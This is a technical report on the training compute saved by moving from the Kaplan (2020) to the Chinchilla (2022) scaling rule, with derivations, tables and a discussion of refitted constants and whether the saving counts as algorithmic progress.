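# How much training compute was saved by the shift from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, and whether it counts as algorithmic progress

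## Two rules for dividing a training budget, and how a saving is measured

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training one on a body of text takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and with a fixed budget of operations, the developer has to choose between a larger model and more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) proposed an early and influential rule that put most of any increase in the budget into larger models. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that model size and the amount of text should grow together. Their rule is popularly named after Chinchilla, the model they built to test it.

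A developer who switches from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule can train a model of the same quality with less computation. The saving grows with the budget, and estimates for the largest budgets range from less than a factor of 2 to more than a factor of 100. Researchers also measure progress in AI methods generally by the computation saved, so the size of this saving affects estimates of how fast those methods improve.

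### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A model's size is its number of parameters (N), the values that training adjusts. The amount of training data (D) is counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used has about 1.4 tokens per word. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent for the right token, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15 percent. Text is not fully predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and the part above that floor is called the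 reducible loss. In the fits by Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute.

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses. A simple approximation ties it to the other two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND over D tokens. This approximation omits some smaller terms, such as the extra work that very long passages require. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in full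 for models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the value of 6ND. 6ND remains the standard estimate. *UberWeb* (2026) uses it for recent open models, but counts only the active parameters in N for mixture-of-experts models, where only part of the network works on any given token.

A budget therefore fixes only the product of N and D. With 10^23 FLOP, doubling the size of the model means halving the amount of text. A model that is too small lacks the capacity to use the text well, and a model that is too large gets too little text to learn from. The division, or allocation, with the lowest loss lies somewhere between these.

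### The Kaplan rule

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They fitted curves to the results and solved for the best model size, N, at each compute budget, C. The best N grew as C^0.73, so the number of training tokens, D, grows as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on about 1.9 times as much text.

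Kaplan and colleagues suggested that "big models may be more important than big data" because larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss in their experiments. A very large model stopped early could therefore beat a small model trained until it no longer improved. They estimated that an efficient run should stop while the loss is still about 10 percent above the level the model would eventually reach, whereas researchers at the time more often trained to within about 2 percent. Compared with that practice, stopping early with a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute.

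Kaplan and colleagues did not expect their rule to hold at every scale. At large enough budgets, it predicts a lower loss than their separate fit for limited data allows. The two fits start to conflict at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a trillion parameters, though the researchers thought these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Within two years, DeepMind came close to that level of compute by training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the Kaplan rule as the baseline for much larger budgets means extending it past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail.

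### The Chinchilla rule

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best allocation in three ways:

- They trained a fixed set of model sizes for four different lengths each, and read off which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best N grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotted against model size, the losses at one budget form a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size. The best N grew as C^0.49.
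- They fitted a single equation to the final losses of all the runs and derived the best size from it. The best N grew as C^0.46.

The equation is the loss formula on which most calculations of the saving depend:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were. A/N^α is the loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the loss from limited training text. The published values, which this report calls the original constants, are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a given budget, replacing D with C/(6N) makes the loss depend on N alone. As N rises, the size term falls and the data term grows. The loss is lowest where a small percentage change in N changes both terms by the same amount, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. The best model size therefore grows as C raised to the power β/(α + β), which is close to one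 half because α and β are similar.

In practice, the Chinchilla rule comes to about 20 training tokens per parameter. The projections from the first set of runs pair a 1-billion-parameter model with 20.2 billion tokens and a 67-billion-parameter model with 1.5 trillion. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, which used the same compute budget, is four times as large and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

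However, the original constants do not give the figure of 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed that those constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula, and got a ratio of around 20, in line with the estimates that do not use the formula. The original fitting procedure had stopped before it reached the best values. The problem is hard to see in the exponents, since 0.46 is close to 0.50, but it can noticeably affect a calculation of compute saved.

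Twenty tokens per parameter is also the best ratio only for a developer who cares solely about training compute. A smaller model takes less compute to run, and developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *UberWeb* lists Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 4,500 per parameter.

### The two rules side by side

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) converts the Kaplan rule into FLOP. For a budget of 10^23 FLOP, this version gives a model of about 222 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 29 billion parameters and 577 billion tokens for the same budget. The table applies both rules to four budgets.

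| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan rule: parameters | Kaplan rule: tokens | Kaplan rule: tokens per parameter | Chinchilla rule: parameters | Chinchilla rule: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 23 | 290 million | 5.8 billion |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 2.8 | 2.9 billion | 58 billion |
| 10^23 | 222 billion | 75 billion | 0.34 | 29 billion | 577 billion |
| 10^25 | 6.4 trillion | 259 billion | 0.04 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion |

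The rules agree almost exactly near 10^19 FLOP, for a model of roughly 300 million parameters. That is within the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues trained. The disagreement appears when a developer extrapolates, and each hundredfold increase in the budget widens the gap in model size by a factor of nearly three. (Later work traces the mistaken exponent to the small size of the 2020 models and to details of how the researchers counted parameters and scheduled training.)

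With the original constants, the Kaplan allocation at 10^23 FLOP leaves about 0.06 of loss from limited model size and about 0.37 from limited data. Most of the reducible loss therefore comes from limited data, yet the rule still puts most additional compute into parameters.

The model size that the Kaplan rule prescribes for a given budget is somewhat uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues read the rule as prescribing 4.68 billion parameters for 10^21 FLOP, while the table gives 7.7 billion. The difference seems to come from a factor of two in how compute is defined. Kaplan and colleagues stated the rule in terms of the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss, which assumes very small batches of text at each step. They estimated that a run with practical batch sizes needs about twice that minimum. Halving the budget before applying their formula gives 4.68 billion. On this reading, 10^23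 FLOP would train a model of about 134 billion parameters on 124 billion tokens. That is still less than one token per parameter, but the allocation is less mistaken than the one in the table, so a saving measured against it would be smaller.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of such a saving is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same result. If one method needs 10^23 FLOP to reach some loss and another needs 2.5 × 10^22, the gain is 4. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use the same idea in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, where they call one algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute.

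The term comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. These techniques improve scores on different tests, and five points on one test may mean more than five on another, so they expressed each improvement as an equivalent increase in training compute. They measure how well a model trained with compute C performs with the technique, then estimate C', the compute needed to train a model that performs as well without it. The gain is C'/C. In their illustration, the technique helps as much as using five times the training compute, so the gain is 5.

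Their recipe requires both models to use their compute optimally, so that C is the least compute that reaches the measured performance. Read strictly, this condition rules out any saving from moving to the Chinchilla rule, because an optimally trained baseline already has the right balance of parameters and tokens. Gundlach and colleagues define the training algorithm more broadly, counting the allocation of parameters and data as part of it, along with the network design and the optimizer. Under this definition, a badly allocated model can serve as the baseline, so the saving can be measured.

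### A single number or a function of compute

The compute-equivalent gain from some methods is roughly the same at every scale, while the gain from others changes with the training budget. If a change to the network halves the compute needed at every scale, the whole curve of loss against compute shifts left by the same distance on a logarithmic compute axis. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* starts with this case and then drops the assumption that the curves are parallel. If the better method's curve is steeper, the horizontal distance between the two grows with the budget, so no single number describes the gain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes compute-independent from compute-dependent advances. It classes rotary positional embeddings, which tell the model where each token sits in a passage, as compute-independent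 and the transformer as compute-dependent.

Gundlach and colleagues distinguish the gain function from a gain multiplier, which most earlier work conflated. The gain function, f(C), covers the whole range of budgets and is defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A gain multiplier is the value of that function at one chosen budget. If the function is constant, the multiplier is the same at every budget, but otherwise it means little unless the budget is stated.

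The gain at a given budget also depends on whether the budget is for the old method or the new one. Gundlach and colleagues index the gain by the old method's compute, whereas C in the recipe of Davidson and colleagues is the improved model's compute. Suppose the gain is 2 when the old method uses 10^21 FLOP, and doubles with every hundredfold increase in the old method's compute. The gain "at 10^23 FLOP" is then 4 if the old method uses 10^23 FLOP, but about 5.1 if the new method does, because the old method would need about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP to match the result.

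The move from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule, the rebalancing, is an unusual scale-dependent gain because it changes only how far the developer's division of the budget is from the best one. The network stays the same, and one loss formula describes the model before and after. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 percent more compute. Larger errors require much more, and the table shows the error in size growing from almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP to a factor of 22 at 10^25. In the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, the two rules first converge in efficiency as the budget grows and then diverge, so the gain does not rise steadily from the smallest budgets.

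One remaining question is how large the gain is at frontier budgets, meaning those of the largest training runs of the day. The answer depends on the loss formula and the reading of the Kaplan rule. It also depends on the year, because frontier budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about 4.1 times a year in the compute of notable models. At that pace, the gain in the invented example above would rise by about 24 percent a year without any new discovery.

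The other question is whether to include such a gain in a measure of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, describes the Chinchilla rule as the correction of one mistake, and objects to treating the growing gain from a one-time change as if algorithms kept improving. But anyone who would otherwise have followed the old rule does save compute, and the saving is greater at larger budgets. Whether to count it depends on what the measure is for, and on whether developers would have followed the Kaplan rule up to those budgets.

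## Calculating the gain from a fitted loss formula

Calculating the gain from rebalancing requires a formula that gives the loss however compute is divided between parameters and training tokens. Gundlach and colleagues use the Chinchilla loss formula with its original constants and treat it as the true loss of any model with N parameters trained on D tokens. They then compare two developers who use the same network architecture and the same kind of text, and differ only in how they divide their compute. One follows the Kaplan rule, and the other uses the division that minimizes loss under the formula. With these constants, that division uses more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

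The calculation first finds the loss that the first developer reaches with compute C, then the smallest budget with which the second developer reaches the same loss. The gain is C divided by that budget.

### The compute needed for a given loss

The floor E is the same for both developers, so only the reducible loss matters:

R = A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues give the allocation that makes R as small as possible when 6ND equals C:

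N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the original constants, G is about 1.34. The best model size grows as C^0.45 and the best amount of text as C^0.55. If these expressions replace N and D in the reducible loss, both terms turn out to shrink at the same rate, as C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is −0.154. About 45 percent of the reducible loss comes from limited size and 55 percent from limited data, whatever the budget. The total is

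R = 1,071 / C^0.1535

Turned round, this gives the compute that a well-divided run needs to reach a chosen reducible loss:

C = 5.4 × 10^19 / R^6.51

Because the exponent is 6.51, modest differences in loss become large differences in compute. If a bad allocation raises the reducible loss by 1 percent, a well-allocated run could have reached the same loss with about 6 percent less compute. If it raises the reducible loss by 10 percent, nearly half of the compute was unnecessary.

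### The loss under the Kaplan rule

Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One such day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and they put the best model for that amount at 1.3 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues convert this into

N = 3.6 × 10^-6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

Under this allocation the two parts of the reducible loss shrink at very different rates. The size term falls as C^-0.248, because 0.73 × 0.34 is 0.248. The data term falls only as C^-0.076, because 0.27 × 0.28 is 0.076. With the coefficients filled in, the reducible loss is

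R = 28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756

The last step puts this loss into the expression for the compute that a well-divided run needs. The gain function is C divided by the result:

f(C) = 1.85 × 10^-20 × C × (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

At a budget of 10^23 FLOP, for example, the Kaplan rule gives 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The size term is then 0.056 and the data term 0.371, for a reducible loss of 0.427. With compute split optimally between parameters and tokens, the formula predicts the same loss from 1.37 × 10^22 FLOP, a 7.3-fold gain. That smaller run trains a model of about 6 billion parameters on 384 billion tokens, which is one thirty-seventh of the size and five times as much text.

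The table evaluates the same expressions at eight budgets. All of its figures are calculations from the formula, and none is a measured loss.

| Budget (FLOP) | Parameters, Kaplan rule | Parameters, best under the formula | Size term, Kaplan rule | Data term, Kaplan rule | Lowest possible reducible loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 270 million | 230 million | 0.553 | 0.745 | 1.296 | 1.0 |
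| 10^20 | 1.4 billion | 640 million | 0.312 | 0.626 | 0.910 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion | 1.8 billion | 0.176 | 0.526 | 0.639 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion | 5.2 billion | 0.100 | 0.442 | 0.449 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 222 billion | 15 billion | 0.056 | 0.371 | 0.315 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion | 41 billion | 0.032 | 0.312 | 0.221 | 18 |
| 10^25 | 6.4 trillion | 117 billion | 0.018 | 0.262 | 0.155 | 46 |
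| 10^26 | 34 trillion | 330 billion | 0.010 | 0.220 | 0.109 | 130 |

Starting a little above 10^22 FLOP, the data term alone under the Kaplan rule is larger than the reducible loss of a run that divides its compute well between parameters and data. A developer with 10^23 FLOP who trained on only 75 billion tokens would end up with a higher loss than one who divided the same budget well, even if the first developer could make the model infinitely large without using more compute.

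At 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives an optimal model size of 117 billion parameters, compared with 289 billion under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The Kaplan rule therefore looks worse here than it would with constants that agree with the rule of thumb, and the refitted constants change the gain.

### Why the rules nearly agree around 10^20 FLOP

With these constants, the Kaplan and Chinchilla allocations coincide at about 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP, for a model of roughly 175 million parameters. At 10^20 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model 2.2 times the optimal size, trained on less than half the optimal amount of text, but the compute gain from switching to the Chinchilla allocation is only 1.2-fold.

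The reason is that loss changes very little near the best allocation. Let k be the factor by which a model is too large for its budget. Because the budget fixes the product of N and D, the amount of text is too small by the same factor. The size term is then k^-0.34 times its best value and the data term is k^0.28 times its best value. Weighting the two by their shares at the optimum gives the gain as a function of k alone:

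gain = (0.45 × k^-0.34 + 0.55 × k^0.28)^6.51

For a model twice the best size, the size term is 21 percent lower and the data term 21 percent higher. These changes almost cancel, so the reducible loss rises by about 2 percent and the gain is 1.16. At ten times the best size they no longer nearly cancel, because the size term can fall by at most 100 percent while the data term can rise without limit. The size term is then 54 percent lower, the data term is 91 percent higher, and the gain is 4.3. At 100 times the best size, the gain is about 120.

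For moderate errors in model size, the gain is approximately given by the simpler formula ln(gain) ≈ 0.31 (ln k)². The extra compute is therefore small at first but grows quickly as the error increases. At k = 2.2 it is about 20 percent, close to the result from the quite different formula of Kaplan and colleagues.

Under the Kaplan rule, model size grows as C^0.73 when it should grow as C^0.452, so the error in size, k, grows as C^0.278. Each tenfold increase in the budget nearly doubles k, which reaches 15 at 10^23 FLOP and about 100 at 10^26 FLOP.

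The compute budget at which the two rules agree is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues report that their formula fits runs at or below 10^21 FLOP less well than larger ones, because the fitting method treats many of the small runs as outliers. The budget at which the rules agree is well below 10^21 FLOP, so it could easily be a fair amount higher or lower than estimated, but this matters little for the gain at large budgets.

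### A changing slope

Gundlach and colleagues describe the rebalancing as a scale-dependent gain that is "not a simple exponent change". In a simple exponent change, the reducible loss under each rule would follow a single power of compute, with a steeper power for the better rule. Both would be straight lines on a chart with logarithmic axes, and the gain would also be a single power of compute, growing by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the budget. Below the budget where the lines cross, the old rule would be better.

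The rebalancing differs from this in two ways. First, the loss under the Kaplan rule is a sum of two powers of compute, so its line bends. At small budgets the size term dominates and falls faster than the best attainable loss. At large budgets the data term dominates and falls slowly. Second, the line for the best allocation is by definition the lowest that the formula permits, so the Kaplan line can touch it but never cross it, and the gain is never less than 1.

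The gain therefore falls before it rises. At 10^16 FLOP the closed form gives a gain of 2.6, because the Kaplan rule makes models too small when extrapolated to such low budgets. The gain shrinks to 1.5 at 10^17 FLOP and to almost exactly 1 where the rules meet. Past that point, it grows by a larger factor with each tenfold increase in compute. It rises 1.5-fold between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, 2.1-fold between 10^22 and 10^23, and 2.8-fold between 10^25 and 10^26.

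### The limiting growth rate

These factors approach a ceiling of about 3.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. As the budget grows, the size term under the Kaplan rule becomes negligible, leaving only the data term, which shrinks as C^-0.0756. The best attainable reducible loss shrinks as C^-0.1535, so the ratio of the Kaplan loss to the best attainable loss grows as C^0.078. Raising that ratio to the power 6.51 gives a gain that grows as C^0.51, and 10^0.51 is about 3.2.

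The same result follows from counting tokens. In the limit of large compute, a Kaplan-rule model is so large that its loss depends only on how much text it has read. A well-divided run needs a fixed multiple of that text to match it. Text grows as C^0.27 under the Kaplan rule, and as the budget to the power 0.548 in a well-divided run, so the budget needed for the well-divided run grows as C^(0.27/0.548), or C^0.49. A developer who follows the Kaplan rule and uses a hundred times more compute therefore gets the benefit of about ten times more, because the rest goes into parameters that the model has too little text to make use of.

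At present budgets this limit is still some way off. The gain grows as C^0.36 around 10^23 FLOP and as C^0.46 around 10^26 FLOP. If training budgets grow about 4.1 times a year, the gain rises by roughly two thirds a year around 10^23 FLOP and nearly doubles each year around 10^26 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues also offer a power law as an approximation for budgets of roughly 10^23 FLOP and above:

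f(C) ≈ 6.13 × 10^-12 × C^0.508

This approximation gives a gain well below that of the closed form over the range where most readers would want to use it. At 10^23 FLOP it gives 3.0 instead of 7.3, at 10^24 it gives 9.5 instead of 18, and at 10^26 it gives 99 instead of 130. At 10^22 it gives 0.92, which would mean that the Kaplan rule beats the best possible allocation.

The approximation leaves out the size term, which at 10^23 FLOP is 13 percent of the reducible loss under the Kaplan rule. Because the calculation raises the loss to the power 6.5, leaving out that 13 percent understates the gain by a factor of about 2.5. The approximation comes within about 10 percent of the closed form only near 10^28 FLOP. Its exponent is correct in the limit of large budgets, but the closed form is more accurate for the gain at a particular budget.

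### Whether the gain stays below 10

Gundlach and colleagues say that the gain, though large, stays below 10 for much of the range of compute in use, from 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP. Their closed form passes 10 at about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than nine tenths of the way along that range on a logarithmic scale, so the statement is correct as worded. However, frontier training runs had passed that point by 2020. GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, where the closed form gives a gain of 11. At Gopher's budget it gives 14.

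These gains are relative to a hypothetical model that follows the Kaplan rule exactly, not to GPT-3 or Gopher. At GPT-3's compute budget, the converted rule gives about 510 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as OpenAI used, so the saving relative to the actual GPT-3 would be smaller.

Training budgets have grown a great deal since then. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the first author of the 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, shows the company's pretraining loss over time. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about that release, puts most of Anthropic's frontier models at no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many at considerably less. That figure includes later training stages, to which the loss formula does not apply. For pretraining budgets between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the closed form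 gives gains of 18 to 130, so the gain at the frontier is no longer below 10.

Much of the disagreement over the size of the gain comes from assuming different compute budgets. When Gundlach and colleagues add up a decade of progress, they use a gain of 3.7 for the rebalancing, which is what the closed form gives at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That budget is their estimate of the 2023 frontier, taken from a trend line through notable models, and is less than a twentieth of GPT-3's training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes the same calculation as rough equality at 10^20 FLOP and a gain of about 10 or more at frontier scales, which is also consistent with the formula.

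An earlier calculation by Ho and colleagues gave smaller gains, from a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 to 4 at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google. At PaLM's budget of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the closed form gives 26, so a difference in budget cannot explain the gap. Ho and colleagues defined one loss function for the Kaplan rule and another for the Chinchilla rule, then calculated how much compute the second needed to match the lowest loss under the first. The two fits used different text, so differences between them affect the answer along with the change in allocation. Using a single loss formula for both developers isolates the change in allocation more cleanly, but the result then depends entirely on that formula.

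### The factor of two in the Kaplan budget

How the Kaplan rule is converted into FLOP affects the calculated gain almost as much as the choice of budget. The rule uses Kaplan and colleagues' minimum compute, but Gundlach and colleagues substitute the full training budget, which is about twice as large.

The difference is in the number of tokens. For a minimum compute of one petaflop/s-day, the summary table in the 2020 paper lists a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 20 billion tokens. Training that model on that many tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or nearly two petaflop/s-days. The conversion by Gundlach and colleagues uses 11 billion tokens for a model of the same size. The 20 billion figure is closer to the 2020 paper's recommendation and fits the reading by Hoffmann and colleagues.

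Halving the budget before applying the rule, with the rest of the derivation unchanged, makes each model about 1.7 times smaller and gives it 1.7 times as much text. The gain is then 1.3 at 10^21 FLOP, 2.1 at 10^22, 3.9 at 10^23, 8.7 at 10^24, 21 at 10^25 and 57 at 10^26. The two rules meet at about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, and the gain at 10^20 is only 1.03, so "rough equality" describes that budget better than it did before. The gain passes 10 at about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, beyond the range that Gundlach and colleagues had in mind.

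The correction does not change the limiting growth rate, because multiplying the budget by a constant does not change any exponent. It lowers the gain by a factor of at most 2.5, but at the largest budgets that changes the gain from "more than 100" to "more than 50". The correction comes from a definition, so settling it requires no further experiments on loss.

### Whose budget, and how far beyond the data

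All of these gains take C to be the old method's budget, and they are much larger if C is the new method's budget. Under the published closed form, a well-divided run of 10^23 FLOP matches a Kaplan-rule run of about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the gain is 26 rather than 7.3. For a well-divided run of 10^25 FLOP, the gain is about 1,300. Measured this way, the gain eventually grows slightly faster than the budget.

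A 1,300-fold gain implies a Kaplan-rule model with more than a quadrillion parameters. No developer has come close to building one, and the formula was not meant for models of that size. The algebra is correct, but it compares a real training run with one that nobody would have attempted.

The problem starts at much smaller budgets. The largest model in the experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues had about 16 billion parameters. The converted Kaplan rule calls for a larger model than that above about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, where the gain is 2.4. Every larger gain in the table therefore depends on the loss of a model bigger than any used to fit the formula. At 10^26 FLOP, the Kaplan-rule model is about 2,000 times the size of the largest model in the experiments.

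The two sides of the comparison are not equally uncertain. The well-divided run that matches the loss of the Kaplan rule at 10^26 FLOP trains a model of about 37 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens. It needs only 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the budget at which Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. The Kaplan run uses about 485 billion tokens, which is just within the range of their experiments.

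The combination of an enormous model with so little text is untested. The Chinchilla formula adds a size term and a data term, so a larger model can never reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited data. If very large models learned more from each token than the formula implies, the Kaplan rule would waste less compute than the closed form suggests, and the gain at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would be smaller. If limited text hurt them more than the formula implies, for instance by making them harder to train well in so few steps, the gain would be larger.

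## How far the answer depends on the formula used

The calculated gain at 10^23 FLOP is 7.3 with the original constants and 3.9 with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues. At 10^26 FLOP, the refitted constants lower the gain from 130 to 39. Both calculations use the same formula and training runs, so the whole difference comes from how well the constants fit the data.

### Two mistakes in the 2022 fit

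One of the mistakes was rounding the data exponent, β. The 2022 paper gives it as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found a more precise value, 0.2849, in comments in the paper's source file. The small difference matters because β is the exponent on the number of training tokens, which is very large. For a run of 100 billion tokens, (10^11)^0.0049 is about 1.13, so the rounded value makes the loss from limited data about 13 percent too high.

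The other mistake was in the search for the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues used an optimizer, a program that adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the mismatch between the formula and the measured losses. They averaged the mismatch over all the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the optimizer stopped too early. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this.

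The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported an implausibly narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent relating the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the 2022 paper used somewhat more than 400. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the exponent at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018.

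| Constant | Original, as published | Original, before rounding | Refitted | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The refitted formula predicts the measured loss more closely than the published one does in 90 percent of the reconstructed runs. The published formula fits poorly mostly because its constants were rounded, but the unrounded constants still fit significantly worse than the refitted ones.

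### The gain with the refitted constants

At 10^23 FLOP, the Kaplan rule still gives 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. With the refitted constants, the size term is 0.055 and the data term is 0.219, for a reducible loss of 0.274. The best allocation is 29 billion parameters and 566 billion tokens, or about 19 tokens per parameter. Its reducible loss is 0.215, so the Kaplan rule's is 1.27 times as high. The best reducible loss shrinks as C^-0.178 under the new constants, so the compute saved is this ratio raised to the power 5.61, or a factor of 3.9.

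The table repeats the calculation for other budgets. Its last column also halves the budget before applying the Kaplan rule, to correct for the factor of two in how Kaplan and colleagues defined compute.

| Budget (FLOP) | Original constants | Original constants before rounding | Refitted constants | Refitted constants, halved Kaplan budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
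| 10^23 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 13 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| 10^25 | 46 | 33 | 17 | 7.6 |
| 10^26 | 130 | 89 | 39 | 17 |

Rounding alone raises the estimated gain by about 30 percent at 10^23 FLOP and by more than 40 percent at 10^26. It inflates the data term for both developers, but it raises the loss more under the Kaplan rule, because that term makes up 87 percent of the reducible loss there and 55 percent under the best allocation.

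The rest of the drop also comes from the data term. If only A and α change to their refitted values, the gain at 10^23 FLOP rises from 5.6 to 5.7. If only B and β change, it falls to 3.8. The new B is five times as large, which alone would increase the loss from limited data, but the larger β outweighs this in runs with more than about half a billion tokens. At 75 billion tokens, the data term is 0.219 instead of 0.328.

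E cancels out of the calculation, but it helps explain why the two formulas give different gains. The refitted value of this loss floor is 0.12 higher, so the new formula attributes some of the loss to the unpredictability of text, where the old one attributed it to a shortage of training data. For the Kaplan-rule model at 10^23 FLOP, the two formulas predict almost the same total loss, 2.08 with the unrounded original constants and 2.09 with the refitted ones. They differ in how much of that loss more text could remove, and the gain depends on that amount.

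With the refitted constants, the gain passes 10 at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly nine times the budget in the original calculation. Each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by at most 2.8, down from 3.2. The 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues use in their tally of progress would become 2.3.

Halving the Kaplan budget lowers the gain about as much as the refit does. The refit corrects a fault in the estimation and the halving corrects a unit, so there is a good case for applying both. Together, they reduce the gain at 10^26 FLOP from 130 to 17.

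The refitted constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues find that, at 10^26 FLOP and above, their fit is consistent with a best ratio between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter. If the exponents stay at their central values, the gain at 10^26 FLOP would be about 12 with a ratio of 4 and about 85 with a ratio of 40, before any halving of the Kaplan budget. These estimates are rough because the uncertainty in the ratio comes partly from the exponents.

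### Why Ho and colleagues found much smaller gains

In the March 2024 version of their paper, Ho and colleagues calculated gains of 1.75 at GPT-2's scale and 4 at PaLM's, which they later lowered to 1.25 and 1.6. At PaLM's budget, the refitted constants reduce the Kaplan-rule gain from 26 to about 10, so they account for only part of the difference from Ho and colleagues' estimates.

Ho and colleagues describe a comparison of two loss formulas that, taken literally, has no answer at PaLM's scale. Kaplan and colleagues' fitted trend gives a loss of about 1.6 for a well-executed training run of that size. In the Chinchilla formula, loss never falls below 1.69, or 1.82 after the refit, so no amount of compute would reach 1.6.

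The two fits used different text, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that their constants depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning. The published gains must therefore come from a calculation somewhat different from the one described.

A likely explanation is that the calculation took only the allocation from a Kaplan formula and judged both allocations by the Chinchilla formula. The 2020 paper contains more than one formula, and they recommend different allocations. The Kaplan rule follows from an equation that relates loss to model size and the number of training steps. Another equation relates loss to model size and the size of a limited dataset, for models that train on it until they stop improving:

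L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

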